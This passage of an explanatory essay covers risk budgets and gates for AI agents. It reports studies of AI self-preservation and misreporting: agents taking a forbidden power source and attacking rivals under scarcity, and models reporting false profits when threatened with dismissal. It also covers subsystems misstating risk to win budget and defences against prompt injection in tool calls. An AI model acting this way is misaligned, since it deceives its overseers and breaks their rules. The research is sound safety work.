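They replayed recorded runs of six models under attack, with these average results:

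| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed | Harmless fields blocked or changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 35.1% | 0% |
| Fixed threshold, modelled on a system called PACT | 2.1% | 27.2% | 6.6% |
| Conformal threshold for the whole call | 6.0% | 27.4% | 16.4% |
| Conformal threshold for each role | 0% | 9.9% | 30.6% |

The separate thresholds stopped every attack but also blocked most of the work that would otherwise have been completed. Replacing a suspicious value with a trusted one, instead of rejecting the call, raised completion to 25.2%.

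How much protection the target gives also depends on how common attacks are, because the rate counts harmless fields too. Attackers had tampered with most of the target fields in these benchmarks, but if they tampered with only 1% of a shop's fields, a gate could let every attack through and still meet a 1% target. Rahman and colleagues describe a version that avoids this problem by calibrating on attacked fields alone.

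### When future cases stop resembling past ones

Exchangeability is the assumption least likely to hold once an agent is in use. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) shows that when it fails, the average risk can exceed the target by at most the total variation distance between the distributions of old and new cases, which is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. If 5% of future episodes are of a new kind and the rest are like the old ones, the average risk can reach almost 6% with a 1% target. The bound is useful only if the operator knows how much the cases have changed. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) instead monitors for change by updating a drift score after each step, and stops the agent or calls a human when an alarm crosses its limit.

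The gate itself can cause the change. Yu and colleagues' replays match live use only if the gate does nothing the agent can notice before stopping the episode. A gate that sends warnings or lets the agent try again will produce episodes unlike those in the log. The models in Chen's live trial, for example, kept proposing risky actions after a refusal. The operator could collect new episodes with the gate running, but a new threshold may change the agent's behaviour again. *Performative Risk Control* (2025) studies this feedback loop.

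Attackers change their methods deliberately. In Rahman and colleagues' tests, the scores relied heavily on finding the attacker's exact text in a field. When the researchers simulated attacks that left no such match, a fixed threshold set on the old attacks let through 4.8% of target fields on average and 60% in the worst case, against a limit of 2%. Recalibrating on the new attacks reduced the average to 0.04%, but this requires examples of the new attack with known outcomes, so it can't protect the first victims.

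Separate thresholds for each role worked better when Rahman and colleagues applied them, unchanged, to eight new combinations of models and attacks. The thresholds met the 2% limit in all eight. Separate thresholds without the conformal correction also met it in all eight, so the success here came from separating the thresholds by role.

An agent that keeps learning is easier to handle in one respect, because the operator can calculate how its behaviour has changed. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from an older version of the agent that the operator knows to be safe. It weights each past action by how much more often the new version would take it. If the old version deleted records in 2% of cases and the new one would do so in 10%, each past deletion counts five times. The method then uses the same past outcomes to cap how far the new version can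 depart from the old one.

This restores the average guarantee for a learning agent, as long as the world responds to each action as it did before. The agent improves less, because it can't move quickly towards actions that the old version rarely took. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) aims for a limit that holds with high probability in each round. It adds a margin for the largest underestimate of risk among all the candidate versions, which also guards against picking a version that only looks safest. The guarantee becomes exact only as the number of rounds grows without bound, so it is weakest when the agent has just started.

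### Control at every moment

A hospital whose contract allows 5% of released answers to be wrong can't rely on the error rate eventually averaging out to that level. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) presents a method for such cases, in which a model keeps learning and an automatic verifier marks each answer right or wrong.

For every candidate threshold, the method keeps an imaginary betting account that starts at 1. After each answer the threshold would have released, it multiplies the account by

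1 − bet × (*F* − target)

where *F* is 1 if the answer was wrong and 0 if it was right. Correct answers make the account grow, and wrong ones shrink it. If the threshold's true error rate is at or above the target, the account can't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 600 is at most 1 in 600. The method trusts a threshold once its account is large enough, and uses the highest one it trusts.

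Stricter targets require many more answers. Suppose an operator has 15 candidate thresholds and accepts a 5% chance of wrongly trusting any of them. Under the paper's split of that 5%, each account has to reach 600. With the paper's cautious bets and no wrong answers, that takes just over 100 answers for a 20% target, about 2,300 for 5% and about 63,000 for 1%. Bolder bets would need fewer answers, and Khosravi and Huo also start the accounts with earlier data.

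They replayed 480 streams of test questions in medicine, law, finance, science and mathematics. Neither their method nor ordinary conformal risk control ever exceeded the limit, but the ordinary method released no answers in 26 of the 48 settings. At the limits they chose for the main comparison, 5% to 25%, their method released 29% to 72% of answers. In five further tests, the models kept training between rounds, and the method stayed within limits of 15% to 40% while releasing at least half the answers. Few principals would accept such loose limits for actions that can do harm.

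In 16 settings, Khosravi and Huo arranged the questions in the worst order they could devise. Ordinary conformal risk control exceeded the limit in four settings. Their method never exceeded it, but released nothing in nine. Yet they describe it as the only method that met the limit and kept working in every setting.

The proof allows the error rate to exceed the target by a margin that shrinks as more answers are released. It also assumes that the error rate never falls as the threshold rises, and that safe thresholds don't quickly become unsafe. The standard version needs a verdict on every answer, including those it holds back. A verifier can check an unreleased exam answer, but not a database change that never ran. The shop could use its $5 trial run as the verifier, although it misses 10% of failures.

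### What a poor score costs

These guarantees hold even when the scores predict harm poorly. If the scores are useless, harmful cases are spread evenly among harmless ones, and the threshold has to fall until few cases of either kind get through.

The table shows how much work this can stop, using the shop's log of 1,000 changes, 20 of which failed. As before, the scores of good and bad changes are assumed to follow bell curves of equal width. A 1% target lets through at most nine of the failures, and a 0.1% target lets through none.

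| AUROC of the score | Good changes allowed, 1% target | Good changes allowed, 0.1% target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 980 | 980 |
| 0.85 | About 890 | About 360 |
| 0.58 | About 570 | About 80 |
| 0.5 (chance) | About 470 | About 47 |

Every row meets the same target. The figure for GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates of its own finished repairs is 0.58. At that value, meeting the stricter target would mean stopping more than 90% of the good changes.

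Rahman and colleagues measured the same effect in the attacks that left no matching text. Their recalibrated thresholds kept harm at or below 0.06% with every score they tried. The gate blocked or changed 84% of harmless fields when it used a score with an AUROC of 0.39, which is worse than chance. This fell to 64% with a score that could still detect fragments of the attacker's text and had an AUROC of 0.70. Another score had an AUROC of 0.74, but the gate still blocked or changed 77% of harmless fields, because meeting a strict harm target depends on how the score ranks the few most deceptive cases, while the AUROC averages over all cases. An operator choosing between scores should therefore compare how much harmless work each one lets through at the intended target.

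## How a limited budget changes what the agent prefers

An agent that plans ahead has to treat its budget as part of its environment. If running out of budget ends its work, its best plan with $100 left can differ from its best plan with $10,000 left, even when the same jobs are available. The threat of running out can make the agent more reckless or more cautious than its principal would want.

### A gamble with the last $100

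Suppose the shop stops charging for actions in advance. Instead, it deducts actual losses from a balance and shuts the agent down when the balance reaches zero. The agent's score is what it earns minus what it loses from the balance. The agent has $100 left and time for one last database change. A failure would cost the shop $40,000 but lower the agent's score by only $100.

| Choice | Average effect on the agent's score | Average result for the shop |
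|---|---|---|
| Leave the database alone | $0 | $0 |
| Make the change after the $5 check | About $485 | $405 |
| Make the change unchecked | $488 | −$310 |

The agent does best by skipping the check, which costs $5 and saves it only $1.80 on average (1.8% of its $100 balance). It would pay for the check only if its balance were above about $278. Economists call such a cap on losses limited liability, after the rule that shareholders can't lose more than they invested.

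The agent chooses differently when it has more work ahead, because if it fails it would lose both its balance and everything it would have earned later. With $4,000 of work to come, the check saves 1.8% of $4,100, or $74, so the agent buys it.

The same threat can make the agent too cautious. Suppose an email would earn $30 but has a 1% chance of a mistake that costs $150. Sending it is worth about $28 to the shop. The agent declines because a mistake would end its run, which makes its expected loss $41 (1% of $4,100). The shop wouldn't lose the $4,000, since it could top up the balance or give the work to another agent.

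### The survival bandit

Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, analyse such agents with a model called a survival bandit. The agent repeatedly chooses among actions with uncertain rewards. Each reward raises or lowers its budget, and the run ends if the budget reaches zero. With a budget of *b*, an outcome with reward *R* counts as

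counted reward = max(*R*, −*b*)

An action's value to the agent is its average counted reward plus the average value of continuing afterwards. The first term encourages gambling. Continuing is worth zero if the budget runs out, so the second term encourages the agent to avoid running out.

In their example, an assistant's budget is a human's satisfaction, and the human leaves when it reaches zero. The assistant has a budget of 10 and one answer left to give.

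| Answer | Possible rewards | True average | Average the agent counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% chance of 10, 10% chance of −20 | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | 95% chance of 10, 5% chance of −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer would serve the human best, but the agent picks the very detailed one. When one answer is left, the agent makes this choice at any budget below 50.

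Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that the distortion disappears when the budget could cover the largest loss at every remaining step. The agent then picks the action with the highest true average. With five answers left, a budget of 500 is enough.

With a small budget and many steps ahead, the agent tends to choose the action most likely to keep it running. One theorem guarantees this when

gain in survival probability ≥ (reward given up + best future − worst future) ÷ best future

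where "best" and "worst" refer to the value of continuing at different budgets. If the future is worth between 970 and 1,000 and the safe action gives up a reward of 10, a gain of 4 percentage points in the chance of survival is enough.

With a small budget near the end, the agent compares only the good outcomes and ignores how bad the others are. This theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the assistant example, it guarantees the gamble only at budgets up to 0.5, far below the true cutoff of 50.

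### Do language models behave this way?

Jarne Ornia and colleagues gave five language models $1 and a choice of two coins. The silver coin always pays $1. The gold coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability, and the game stops if the money runs out. If the player can't lose more than it has, choosing gold first in a three-round game gives an expected final balance of $6.88, against $6.50 for choosing silver first.

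The three reasoning models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose gold, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash chose silver. When the prompt asked for a fast, intuitive answer, the reasoning models chose silver too. More computation can therefore help an agent find a gamble that its principal wouldn't want. With ten rounds, all five models chose silver, which is the better choice. But in its published working for that game, Gemini 2.5 Pro counted the full $10 loss, so it reached the right answer without weighing limited liability against survival. The researchers offer the test as an illustration, not a statistical result.

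Models also depart from the best response to a budget in ways this theory doesn't predict. *R³-Bench* (2026) had models divide one reasoning budget among several problems. When the budget was tight, most models missed problems mainly because they had used it up on others. With a looser budget, four models missed problems mainly because they stopped too early.

Scarcity can also affect whether agents follow rules. In a simulation from *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025), agents running Qwen-2.5-72B took small, equal amounts from a shared battery, then all turned to a forbidden power source once the battery was empty. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) reports that larger models attacked other agents at rates above 80% under extreme scarcity. In both simulations, running out of resources threatened the agent's survival, a much stronger threat than using up a daily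 allowance.

### Correcting the incentive

Increasing the penalty for the worst outcome has no effect here, because an assistant with a budget of 10 counts a loss of 10 whether the penalty is 100 or 1,000. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that the principal can instead reward an alternative that shares no outcomes with the dangerous action. A bonus of more than 8 for the outcome in which the human is neutral would make the assistant ask for more detail. That prevents the disaster, but the human gets a reply worth 1 when a moderate answer would have been worth 7.

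Their other correction is to make the agent plan further ahead. In one of their calculations, the agent takes the risky action with a horizon of 100 steps but not with one of 200. A balance that resets at midnight shortens the horizon, because it gives the agent a last step every day. The shop could carry the balance over to the next day, or score the agent on the full $40,000 loss even after stopping the agent.

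An action budget with a gate is less exposed to this problem. Gains don't refill it, and an agent with $100 left can't make a database change charged at $1,600. But if the agent's objective counts only the charge, the agent still treats a possible $40,000 loss as a $1,600 cost. And if unused allowance expires at midnight, the agent gains by spending its last $1,600 at 11:55 on a job worth $1. Requiring every job to earn at least the budget's shadow price would prevent this last-minute spending.

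### Subsystems that report their own risks and needs

An allocator often depends on information from the subsystems that compete for the budget. Suppose the shop trains each subsystem to finish as many jobs as possible. After the check, the database change has a 0.2% chance of failing and a charge of $1,600. If the database subsystem reports 0.05% instead, the charge falls to $400, which frees $1,200 for its other jobs.

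A subsystem can gain in the same way by overstating its need. Suppose the allocator divides $100 of computation in proportion to requests, and two subsystems need $50 each. If one asks for $100 and the other asks for $50, the first gets $67 and the second gets $33. If both ask for $100, each gets $50, but the requests no longer contain any information about need.

There is some evidence that language models misreport under pressure. In *Survive at All Costs* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), four models each prepared a company's annual reports five times. The instructions said that consecutive losses would lead to the agent's dismissal and that it might not be fully monitored. All the reports for the two profitable years were accurate. In the three loss-making years that followed, the models reported false profits in 7, 10 and 14 of the 20 runs. The threat applied in every year, so the comparison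 doesn't separate its effect from the effect of having losses to report. The models, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, are also well behind current ones.

Measuring a subsystem from outside removes the need for it to report on itself. A separate forecaster can estimate the risk, as it can for a single agent's charges, and a meter can compare the tokens a subsystem requested with the tokens it used. But a subsystem can waste tokens to make an inflated request look accurate.

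A scoring rule rewards a forecast according to what happens. Statisticians call it proper when honesty pays best on average, as with the quadratic rule that Hathidara used to train agents. If the true probability is *p* and the subsystem states *c*, the quadratic rule gives

average score = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*c* − *p*)²

Only the last term depends on the forecast, and it is smallest when *c* = *p*. But the term is tiny for rare events, so stating 0.05% instead of 0.2% lowers the average score by only 0.00000225. If each dollar of freed budget is worth 10 cents to the subsystem, the false report is worth $120 to it. A full point of score would have to be worth about $53 million to deter the false report.

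A logarithmic rule, which scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, reacts more strongly to errors about rare events. For the rule to reward honesty, a point would have to be worth about $94,000. At that value, if a failure occurred, the false report would cost the subsystem about $131,000 more than an honest one. A subsystem that can't lose that much has limited liability again, so the rule no longer rewards honesty.

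Scoring works better for common events. If 20% of edits of a certain kind fail, stating a 10% chance of failure lowers the average quadratic score by 0.01, over 4,000 times as much as in the database example. Scoring also requires an outcome, and a refused action doesn't produce one. In addition, a subsystem that can influence the outcome might make its own prediction come true.

If a subsystem paid $40,000 for each failure, it would pay the correct $80 per change on average, and the shop would not need an honest forecast. But a subsystem with only $2,000 can pay no more than that for a failure, so it pays $4 per change on average. The shop could instead raise the charges of a subsystem that fails more often than it predicted, but this takes too long when failures are rare. Over 1,000 changes, a reported failure rate of 0.05% implies 0.5 failures on average, while the true rate of 0.2% implies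 2. A rule that flags three or more failures would catch the underreporting only about a third of the time. The shop would do better to use scores for frequent, cheap errors and outside estimates for rare, expensive ones.

### Whose attitude to risk the budget should express

Even accurate risk estimates don't settle how much weight a bad outcome should get. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes two approaches. A proxy agent copies its user's attitude to risk, as a good personal representative would. With an off-the-shelf tool, the developer sets or limits that attitude, much as experts put together the few portfolios that savers can choose from in a retirement plan.

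The choice between a well-designed tool and a proxy depends partly on why people care about risk. Suppose a financial adviser gambles a cautious client's retirement savings and wins. If the client cares only about money, the adviser has done no harm, and this view favours a well-designed tool. If the client also objects to anyone taking such risks with the savings, the adviser has done harm despite the profit, and this view favours a proxy.

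A developer can compromise between the two by copying the user's attitude within limits, letting users adjust a default, or making the agent more cautious when the stakes are higher. The shop's owner might choose the risk measure and its level, while the developer rules out settings that no reasonable owner would need.

When nobody knows the user's attitude to risk, the philosopher Lara Buchak recommends assuming the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. For example, a driver should ask passengers before setting off with broken seat belts, but needn't ask before repairing them and arriving late. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this rule already assumes risk aversion, because it treats losses as worse than missed gains. A client can also reasonably complain when an overcautious adviser misses a good investment.

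An attitude to risk that makes sense for a single decision may not make sense for a long series of them. Many people would refuse a coin toss that wins $1,000 or loses $750, but a hundred such tosses win $12,500 on average and lose money overall only about 7% of the time. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, asks whether designers should consider an agent's choices one at a time, as a single user would, or all together. Considering them together supports taking more risk only if the principal can survive the losses along the way. A thousand checked database changes would earn the shop $405,000 on average, but with about an 86% chance of at least one $40,000 loss. If the first such loss would close the shop, it would never earn the gains from later changes.

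People other than the principal may also bear the losses. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that drives 30 mph over the speed limit because its user hates being late. The user's tolerance for risk doesn't justify endangering other drivers. An action budget that counts only the principal's losses also ignores harm to others, and a leak of customer records may harm the customers far more than the shop. Harm to others therefore needs a separate limit that the principal can't relax.

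### The attitude the model already has

If the principal doesn't specify an attitude to risk, the agent acts on the model's own. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on gambles with two equally likely outcomes and found that newer models were mostly close to risk neutral. Five of the nine chose differently depending on who would benefit, and all five were at least as cautious when playing for a human as when playing for themselves or another AI. For example, Claude Opus 5 valued a gamble with an average payoff of 10 tokens at 9.1 tokens when playing for itself and 8.0 when playing for a person.

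A trial with small sums may not show how a model handles large ones. As the average value of a gamble rose from $10 to $10 million, Claude Sonnet 5's discount for risk grew from about 10% to 24%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from about zero to 8%. A trial with 50-50 gambles also shows little about how a model would handle a 0.2% chance of losing $40,000.

Prompts can change a model's attitude to risk, but only roughly. In *AlphaAgents* (2025), an investment agent recommended selling a stock when prompted to be risk-averse and buying it when prompted to be risk-neutral. A risk-seeking prompt gave nearly the same results as the risk-neutral one.

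Training can aim for a particular degree of caution. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four models on a written description of an agent that would value a coin toss for $100 at about $38. That value comes from the entropic risk measure with γ set to 0.01 per dollar. The training worked much better on the two Gemma models than on the two Qwen models, although the larger Gemma was too cautious on every test close to the intended threshold. All four models also became more likely to prefer immediate rewards. That side effect could matter for budgets, because a short horizon makes an agent with a small balance gamble.

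The degree of caution also has to suit the stakes. If γ were 0.01, the charge for the shop's checked database change would be about $39,400, compared with $1,018 at the earlier value, so the agent could almost never make the change.

### Changing the attitude as circumstances change

A designer can also make an agent's risk aversion depend on the resources it has left. *Risk-aware Planning in BDI Agents* (Killough, Bauters and colleagues, 2016) simulated three robots trying to reach a nuclear reactor over bridges, some of them narrow and risky. The mission succeeded if one robot arrived. The planner subtracted a penalty for variable outcomes from each action's expected reward. This penalty grew whenever a robot was lost, so the remaining robots took safer routes.

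Adjusting the level of caution led to a higher success rate than ignoring risk, and earned more reward than keeping caution fixed. In tests with a single robot, with 1,000 runs at each setting, the success rate rose with risk aversion up to a point and then fell, because a very cautious robot stopped making progress towards the reactor.

Similarly, the shop should use a stricter risk measure when it can absorb less loss, for example after a failure has used up part of its cash reserve. Tightening the measure whenever the agent's balance falls would counteract the temptation to gamble with the last $100. But a nearly empty daily allowance may only mean that the agent has been busy, whereas losing a robot leaves the mission more dependent on the others.
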